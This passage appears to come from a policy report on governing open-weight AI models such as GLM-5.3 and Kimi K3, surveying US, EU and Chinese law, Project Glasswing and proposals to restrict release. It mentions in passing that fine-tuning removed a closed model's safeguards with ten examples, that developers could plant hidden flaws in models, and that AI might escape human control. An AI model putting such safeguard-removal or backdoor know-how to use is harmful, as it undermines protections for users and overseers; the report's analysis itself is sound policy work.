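The government did collect evidence through CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for using such evidence to impose a restriction. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released, which was early enough to warn defenders but too late to influence the release. CAISI and its British counterpart did better with Kimi K3, which they tested before its weights were public. Once people have downloaded a model, a government can still act on hosts and users and help potential victims protect themselves,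 but it can't effectively keep the weights from a determined criminal.

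## Which governments can reach the developers

An earlier CAISI assessment of GLM-5.3 would have given defenders more time, but it could not have stopped the release, because the American government can't give orders to a company in Beijing. The 2023 argument assumed that the governments writing the rules could reach the developers. To do that, a government has to know who made a model and have some way to make that company act. The American government could do both with OpenAI and Meta, so people had little reason in 2023 to treat identifying a developer and compelling it to act as separate problems.

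The leading Chinese developers are easy to identify. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai put their names on their models, publish papers about them and sell access to them. It is harder to find out who has modified or renamed a model, as with Rakuten AI 3.0, but that problem has little to do with the original developer's nationality.

It is much harder for a foreign government to compel these developers. A government can compel a company that has staff, offices or money in its territory, and it can pressure one that wants something from it, such as chips or access to customers. All three companies are headquartered in China, so they answer first to Beijing. Western governments have more power over the people and companies in their own countries who host or use the models.

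Anderljung and colleagues expected the threat of losing customers to be enough to make developers comply. This threat works well against a company whose model is closed. If the EU shut out a company that served its model only through an API, the company would lose its European sales and Europeans would lose access to the model. If the model were open-weight, the company would still lose sales, but Europeans could keep using the model.

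How much this worries a developer depends on its foreign revenue. Z.ai offers its models on Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so it has something to lose. But its product director, Li Zixuan, has said a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API" (quoted in Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank). If he is right, many American users of Z.ai's models run the weights themselves or pay another company to do it, and Z.ai would lose little if the US government shut it out.

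### Voluntary agreements after 2023

A company can sign a voluntary agreement wherever it is based. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu (now called Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework defining the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

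The Seoul promise to protect model weights, like the White House one of 2023, covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so companies remain free to publish theirs. The promise about intolerable risks should still apply to an open release, since publishing the weights is a way of deploying a model. GLM-5.3 would have been a good test of this, but its model card gives no results from Z.ai's two weeks of safety work, so outsiders can't tell what limit the company applied, if any. Z.ai could also argue that the promise did not apply, because the Seoul text uses the British definition of frontier AI, which GLM-5.3 probably doesn't meet.

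In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through China's AI industry alliance. Their promises included testing their models by attacking them, protecting data and being more open about what the models can do. DeepSeek published R1's weights a month later, and there is no sign that anyone in China thought this broke the commitments.

All the signatories of the White House accord of 29 September 2026 are American: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might object before Meta or Nvidia published the weights of a dangerous model, but the accord does nothing about Chinese models.

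Of these agreements, only the Seoul one included both Western governments and a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, Z.ai, and the governments cannot enforce it. The agreement may have made Z.ai more willing to delay GLM-5.3, but the company's surprise at the model's hacking ability explains the delay just as well.

### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there, unless its model is open-source and has no systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, test their models, and order them to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is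 higher.

To use these powers on GLM-5.3, the Commission would probably first have to designate the model as having systemic risk, since it may fall below the compute threshold. The Commission could then ask Z.ai for its safety tests and fine the company if it refused. If Z.ai had no money in Europe, the fine would be hard to collect, though Z.ai might pay to keep its European customers. An order to withdraw the model could end Z.ai's own service in Europe and might persuade hosting sites to take down the weights. A recall would achieve very little, because Z.ai doesn't know who has GLM-5.3.

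The EU can more easily enforce its rules against European companies that build products on a Chinese model than against the model's developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's market, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU counts as the model's provider. A Chinese developer could avoid the AI Act's duties by adding a sentence to its licence. The duties would then fall on a European firm that never saw the training data and may be unable to repeat the safety tests. This gives the EU a company it can fine and may discourage European firms from using such models, but it does not make the models safer.

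The best-known European actions against a Chinese developer concern personal data. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and that June Berlin's authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both authorities objected to data going to China, which does not happen when a European company runs the weights on its own machines. The European Commission does not seem to have announced any order or fine against a Chinese developer under the AI Act by early December 2026, when it had held the power to issue either for only four months.

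### American measures in force

The clearest American measure applies to the government's own computers. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but the order became public only in October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. It is based on a 2018 law on government supply chain security. Agencies can apply for exceptions, and DHS will review the order every year (ExecutiveGov, *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, 2026). Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

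Most of the department's reasons apply to DeepSeek's own service. The company collects personal data when people open an account, stores data on servers in China, and could pass on what federal employees type. None of this happens if an agency runs downloaded weights on an American machine. The order also says the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, which would be a reason to avoid the weights too. But the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, so the evidence for removing the weights is weak.

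The order also names only one developer. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to it but does not stop anyone in America from downloading its models.

Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. A January 2025 rule came closest. It would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Even a stricter version would have done little to control a model that a Chinese company publishes from China.

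That conclusion is fair for exports but too strong for American law as a whole. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. It could perhaps use the same power against companies that host Chinese models or sell products built on them. Nobody seems to have tested whether the power covers free downloads, and even if it does, it would bind only people in America.

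### What Washington has considered

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people familiar with a closed meeting, who said officials told American developers on 4 August that the programme would not include Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders could not check the programme's scope because the administration had not published its framework, which may remain private.

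The exemption probably matters less than it sounds. The US government could not have required Moonshot or Z.ai to take part in a voluntary programme, and CAISI can test their models once the weights are public, as it did with GLM-5.2 and later GLM-5.3. The exemption may affect the American companies more, because they go through a review that their cheaper rivals can skip. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, rejected that approach and predicted that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

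Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. The legal case would depend on proof of distillation, which outsiders still haven't seen for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Sanctions could cut a company off from American customers, banks and cloud providers. They would hurt Moonshot more than they would hurt people already using K3, although American companies might then hesitate to use the company's models.

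In November, three people told Reuters that the administration was considering whether to require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times, which carried the report, described this as a way to discourage use of the models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. At that point, apart from the limits on government use, American officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company for its models.

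### The House committees' report

Congress has been more alarmed. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China began investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and they published the results on 20 November. They drew on classified briefings and on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee make five findings:

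1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. They choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
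4. China distributes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for them.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss problems.

The evidence for the first two is good. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter covers only part of the American market, so the overall share could be higher or lower. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" because it could not adapt them as freely.

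The fourth finding mixes a public policy with a guess about its purpose. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described low-cost exports as a way to create lasting dependence. But Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish weights. GLM-5.3's licence requires only the largest sellers of access to deal with Z.ai, which looks more like an attempt to earn money than an attempt to create dependence.

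The finding about security is the weakest. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. He notes that DoorDash already treats the models' outputs as untrusted, checks that nobody has tampered with the files, and relies on overlapping safeguards, which are sensible precautions with an American model too. Still, a developer under government pressure could deliberately plant a hidden flaw, and that risk deserves a separate check. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have better evidence than they published.

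The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. An intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is useful as a warning about delay but less convincing about cost, because companies can often replace a model without visiting every site where they use it. The chairmen say, however, that replacing a model can take months of work. Their better point is that nobody has a list of the products that contain a renamed Chinese model.

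The report makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several that would extend the DeepSeek order. Under these, the government would prohibit all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop paying for them with federal cybersecurity grants. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the committees also want a national initiative to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to the leading American models for training.

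Nearly all of this applies to American buyers and developers, over whom Congress has power. The report may already have had some effect without becoming law. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It also had another motive, since its owner, SpaceX, makes the Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train.

A bill that Congress was considering in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). In early December 2026, the American measures stood as follows:

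| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek products | In force | Federal civilian agencies |
| Entity List restrictions on Z.ai | In force | Exporters to the company |
| Bill to promote American open models | Proposed in Congress | Nobody yet |
| House committees' 12 recommendations | Proposed | Nobody |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened publicly | Nobody yet |
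| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion, according to unnamed people | Nobody yet |
| Exemption of open weights from voluntary tests | Reported by unnamed people | Nobody, since the tests are voluntary |

### What Chinese law covers

The Chinese government can compel all three developers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public in China a service that could influence opinion. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's rules for domestic services as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring.

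These rules apply to services for the public in China. A developer that published weights for foreigners but offered no service in China would seem to fall outside them. The big developers also offer services in China, so they have to deal with the regulator. But a check on what a chatbot tells Chinese users is not designed to show whether someone abroad could use the weights to hack a bank.

Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks Beijing can certainly stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That is plausible, particularly for K3, which attracted worldwide attention before its weights were released. But perhaps no government office had seriously examined the risk.

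Cheung and Wang give several reasons why Beijing would want the releases to continue. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open weights let developers in other countries improve Chinese models with their own hardware. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their chips to a model whose weights they have. Government departments, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

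An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. The engineer argued that few people have the hardware to run such models at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. This may be true of Kimi K3, but it was less true a few months later of GLM-5.3-Flash, which Anthropic's testers used to build a browser attack for $20.40 in fees.

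### Two readings of Beijing's intentions

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster points out that openness was only the first of four views in the speech, and that the second called for stronger awareness of risk and for security and controllability. Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, before large language models existed. Some observers nevertheless took Xi's use of it as a decision to keep publishing weights whatever the risk.

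Ten days before the speech, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the meetings. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that the talks covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that American models such as Claude Mythos had increased the government's concern. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, quoted the researcher Mark Witzke, who thought Beijing might come to see such models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

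Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards tiered control. Their main example is a proposal by Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, presented in May at a meeting held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under his proposal, developers would only have to register basic open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would not normally publish technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those that could help make biological or chemical weapons. In late July an account run by the state broadcaster explained the tiered approach to the public.

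This shows that the idea has support near the government, but scholars' proposals are often not adopted, and Cheung and Wang acknowledge that none of it was law in August. Webster, writing four days after them, concluded that Beijing had embraced open models while giving equal weight to security, and had not decided how to balance the two. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change its policy, because the state already watches Chinese networks closely enough. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely to change it.

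The release of the GLM-5.3 weights tested Webster's argument almost immediately after his article came out. GLM-5.3 could build attacks nearly as well as Mythos Preview. Z.ai had announced this two weeks before releasing the weights, and the Chinese government did not stop the release.

### The Chinese export list of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), which carries the announcement, classes 23 of them as AI technologies. Chinese companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one.

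The law firm Akin describes the AI entries in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The prohibited group includes certain tools that use AI to write malicious code and evade detection. The restricted group includes AI for finding vulnerabilities, if it meets set benchmarks. It also includes the weights, source code and architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions at the time of export:

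- The developer trained it with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

The Straits Times' account of the draft suggests that these controls would cover a large model only if its developer had also trained it on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. Akin treats such data as a separate ground for restriction, as does the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The two firms are probably right, since they worked through the draft entry by entry.

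If they are, the Chinese draft identifies the leading Chinese models better than American law does. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the condition on size even though its training probably took only about a fifth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. GLM-5.3 is too small and took too little compute, but it might qualify through its ranking. With rankings, however, a company may not know whether the rule covers its model until shortly before release.

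The draft is far gentler on open weights than this list suggests. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the commerce ministry's explanation for Xinhua. The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it leaves China:

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Its developer has already published it | Exempt |
| Its developer publishes it for the first time | Automatic licence |
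| It runs on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| It runs on somebody else's machines abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Foreigners use it through an API or app | Not covered |
| A lightweight version runs on users' devices | Not covered |

The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it reports the export. The proposal would therefore give Beijing notice of an open-weight release but little time to examine the model. It would not limit foreign access to Chinese AI services, although Reuters' sources described talks about such limits in July.

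Cyber models could be an exception. The ministry offers automatic licences only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not get one to publish a prohibited technology. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking might count as prohibited malicious-code technology, as a restricted tool for finding vulnerabilities, or as neither. GLM-5.3 seems to be exempt because it is already public, but the question could arise for its successor.

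One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology in the draft. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, licensing model weights to foreign users requires registration. How this applies to an open release, which licenses the weights to everyone, is less clear. The form requires the recipient and the country, which a developer that publishes on Hugging Face can't name. Akin considers the scope of the registration duty unsettled.

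The consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*, defended the draft as a routine revision that keeps open-sourcing easy. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal.

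The draft supports Cheung and Wang's view of the form Chinese policy is taking. The ministry says in its full answers, which appear in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that the exceptions reflect the idea of managing technology by tier and category. Webster still seems right that Beijing has not decided how strict to be, because the middle tier in Chen's proposal would require a real security assessment, while the draft would give most open releases an automatic licence. The final list, and what officials do with the first cyber model that falls under it, will be better evidence of Beijing's policy than the speeches have been.

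### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American officials who want a Chinese developer to delay a release have to persuade Beijing. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. They planned another exchange by November, but by early December neither seems to have announced an agreement on open weights.

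Washington and Beijing do share an interest in the subject. In October the Chinese commerce ministry said it wanted to work with other countries on the risk of AI technology spreading and getting out of control, and it specifically mentioned criminals and other non-state groups. Through an incident channel, Washington could tell Beijing that attackers were using a particular Chinese model. Beijing could then ask the developer to strengthen the safeguards on its own service or hold back the next version, but neither government could reach the weights already on the attackers' computers.

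## Proposals to keep, widen or replace the category

By early December 2026 the talks between Washington and Beijing had produced no rule on open weights, and people still disagreed about what such a rule should cover. There are four main proposals. Governments could keep frontier AI as a category for the leading developers, widen it to every model with dangerous capabilities, restrict the most capable open weights, or put their effort into hosts, users and defence. The proposals need different parts of the 2023 argument to hold:

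| Proposal | Dangers appear first at the frontier | Few developers can reach it | Developers control released models | Governments can reach the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the category for the leaders | Needed | Needed only for those who get there first | Needed for the leaders' models | Needed for the leaders |
| Widen it to all dangerous models | Not needed | Needed, though a few dozen would be manageable | Needed only until release | Needed for every capable developer |
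| Restrict the most capable open weights | Not needed | Needed, or someone else publishes an equivalent | Needed only until release | Needed for developers, or at least for hosts and users |
| Move the effort to hosts, users and defence | Useful as a warning | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but governments must reach hosts and users |

### Keep the category for the leaders

Closed leading models built complete browser attacks some months before open models did, so a government that watches only the leading models gets advance warning. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains how such a warning is useful in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to people who fear that AI will help terrorists build biological weapons or hack power grids. They often conclude that governments must prevent such models from spreading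 at all by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner shares their fear but thinks this policy would fail and would significantly restrict people's freedom.

Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of target. The best model costs more to train each year, while any given level of ability gets rapidly cheaper to reproduce. A government that wants to know who is closest to the most advanced AI has a "frontier target" and can follow the few largest computing clusters. Keeping a certain level of hacking ability away from criminals is a "fixed-capability target", which requires the government to watch more people every year. She compares the second target to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land,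 because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes that governments use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer" (also called an adaptation window). They could train the people who run critical infrastructure, get the best models built into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. They could also lengthen the window by delaying open releases a little or forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She thinks the habit of keeping new leading models private for some months is valuable for this reason.

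On this view, the frontier category is worth keeping as a warning of new capabilities, though it can't stop them from spreading. Toner herself acknowledges that the window for adapting may be too short. Several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Something close to the second case happened in August 2026, when Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 through further post-training of GLM-5.2, which was already public. Toner argues that making the most of whatever time defenders have is better than trying to hold the capability back forever. She limits the argument to misuse and has much less faith in adaptation as an answer to AI that escapes human control.

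### What Project Glasswing fixed

Project Glasswing is the first large test of the idea. Anthropic (2026) launched it on 7 April with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. On 2 June the company added about 150 more, many in industries such as power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

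Most accounts put the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, which makes the window 143 days. In its June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published one that came close, at least in building exploits, less than three months later.

The partners did well with their own code, finding the 10,000 flaws credited to the programme. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

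Open-source software was much harder, because volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and estimated that 6,202 of the 23,019 flaws it found were serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The next day, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted that the company's dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 disclosures across all severities.

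Anthropic gave reasonable excuses. Maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, most of the reports were recent, and some repairs appear without announcement. Anthropic also admitted that the programme was adding to an overloaded system. Serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Any flaw reported after 30 May was still within the 90-day period when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

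The security company VulnCheck checked the numbers again on 8 September, eleven days after the release. Anthropic's dashboard then showed 421 patches, but its ledger of individual findings listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth of its findings to maintainers. By the higher count, maintainers had patched about 90 flaws a month since May. In May Anthropic expected to end up with nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws in open-source code. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to fix them, even if they fixed nothing else.

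Two months later the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes this gap and adds that maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. This criticism is too harsh on the project as a whole. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's own data and found it only partly justified. Outsiders can see only the open-source work, and the ledger does not include whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

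A patch also protects nobody until people install it, and until then it can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench scores show how good it is at using such clues. So the 143 days seem to have done real good at companies that control their own code, but rather little for the open-source software that most of them also use. Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. There were too few people to check reports, write repairs and get them installed, and another month or two of delay would not have done much to change that.

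### Widen it to every dangerous model

GLM-5.3 fell outside most of the 2023 definitions, although it could do nearly as much damage as a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. One remedy is to apply the same duties to any model with dangerous capabilities, regardless of its rank, openness or country of origin. Anderljung and colleagues wanted something similar in 2023, but they expected those capabilities to stay with a few developers for longer.

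Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the inconsistency that bothers supporters of this view. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek then published an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They concede that general scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but nobody was required to check before its weights were released.

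One proposal is to set tiers of access based on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, through a process like the one they now use to apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use it without receiving its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for either kind of access. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry.

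The sandbox is the more promising half of the plan. Credentialed downloads didn't keep the first LLaMA off public websites, and every approved researcher is another possible source of a leak. Medical databases carry the same risk, but a leaked model is useful to many more people than leaked patient records.

A more detailed plan came in November 2026 from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Its authors work at Concordia AI and at Z.ai itself, and they go through six steps:

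1. **Identify the risks.** These include deliberate misuse and accidents, such as a harmless round of fine-tuning that happens to damage the safeguards. The framework leaves out loss of control, because its authors see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.
2. **Set thresholds.** The developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled team could get out of it, and how much harm society could withstand. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.
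3. **Analyse the model.** Before release, the developer tries to strip out the safeguards and train the model for harmful tasks, then compares the result with what is already available.
4. **Evaluate the result.** In the green zone the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone it releases the model in stages or only to vetted users. In the red zone it suspends the release.
5. **Reduce the risks.** The most durable method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. The developer can also publish detailed test results and mark the weights so that others can trace copies.
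6. **Govern the process.** The developer needs internal reviews and incident reports, and so do the companies that host or modify the model.

This proposal clearly improves on plans that assume a developer can roll a model back. Developers would run worst-case tests like OpenAI's as a routine part of a release and review the total risk from successive releases.

The yellow zone is the weak point, because staged release gains time but doesn't otherwise lower the risk if the last stage is full publication. In Tse and colleagues' example, GLM-5.3, the whole process took two weeks. The thresholds also depend on how resilient "the receiving society" is, but published weights reach every society at once. A developer could decide in good faith that American banks are ready for a model, then expose hospitals in a much poorer country by releasing it. The developer also does most of the judging, and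 without Z.ai's safety results, outsiders can't tell which zone it would have put GLM-5.3 in.

It is also unclear who would make a developer follow either plan. Özcan and colleagues say that current practice is voluntary, and Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible for a modified model. A company that spends two months on tests may lose customers to a competitor that skips them.

The most plausible enforcers are probably the Chinese government and the websites that distribute weights. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules and specify prohibited uses. Beijing could make export licences conditional on meeting a standard that a Chinese company helped to write. Hugging Face could ask for worst-case test results before it lists a very capable model. Neither has done so, but both could act even if the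 United States lacks jurisdiction over Chinese companies.

### Restrict the most capable open weights

Other proposals would go further and let a government block a model. The mandatory reviews Amodei proposes and the House committees' proposed limits on Chinese models are both meant to do this.

These measures address different dangers, though people often confuse them. A review before release could stop a dangerous model from reaching criminals. A ban on using Chinese models protects users from hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the same models. A power company that removed every Chinese model from its network would be just as exposed to an attack planned with GLM-5.3.

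The argument for reviewing open models before release is that nobody can withhold the weights once they are public. One good objection from critics is that an American review would bind Meta and OpenAI but not Z.ai or Moonshot. American companies would then release fewer open models, and people who wanted open weights would get more of them from China.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction shifts risk elsewhere if people have no supervised alternative, because they turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or unaudited providers. By his account, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For most other countries, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company can't switch off.

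The need is real, but his evidence that restriction makes people less safe is weak. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people evade rules, but not how many people obey them or whether the evaders do more harm than everyone would do without the rules.

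He is more convincing on safeguards. In one experiment he describes, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and less than $0.20 in fees. A rule that covered only open weights would not apply to this case. Closed models still differ from open ones, since OpenAI can inspect the training data or withdraw the service.

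An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes a broader objection about the effort nonproliferation requires. For nuclear weapons, it has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and even military confrontation, and it was somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Weights have no such physical bottleneck once they are public. Training still needs a lot of chips, so the contrast with uranium fits the spread of finished models better than the building of new ones.

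Defenders of restriction can reply that an imperfect rule is still useful if it causes delay, and Toner agrees on this point. She suspects that many who speak of nonproliferation really want to hold back open releases for a year or two. If so, the disagreement is about how long to wait and who can enforce the delay, and the second question is harder.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a mandatory review would burden it less than it would burden an open competitor, because Anthropic can fix a closed model after release and so needs less certainty beforehand. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models. In July 2026 it introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance, one of several coalitions that aim to secure open-source software. Tse and colleagues cite the alliance's launch announcement to support the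 claim that open weights keep defenders from having to depend on a few closed providers. Özcan and colleagues note that a company may publish weights to turn a rival's product into a cheap commodity, or to raise demand for its own other products, which would fit Meta's behaviour quite well.

Governments also have an interest in open weights, though not necessarily Chinese ones. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a state that holds a model's weights can't lose them when the vendor changes its policy. This was a real concern for the US government, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a good reason to rely more on tests that several parties with different interests have repeated.

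### Move the effort to hosts, users and defence

If developers are numerous, foreign or no longer in control of their models, a government can leave them alone and try to limit the harm the models do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling which models exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It urged governments to also reduce the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote it, had led the 2023 paper on frontier regulation, so the category's best-known advocate had published a complement to that approach before DeepSeek became famous.

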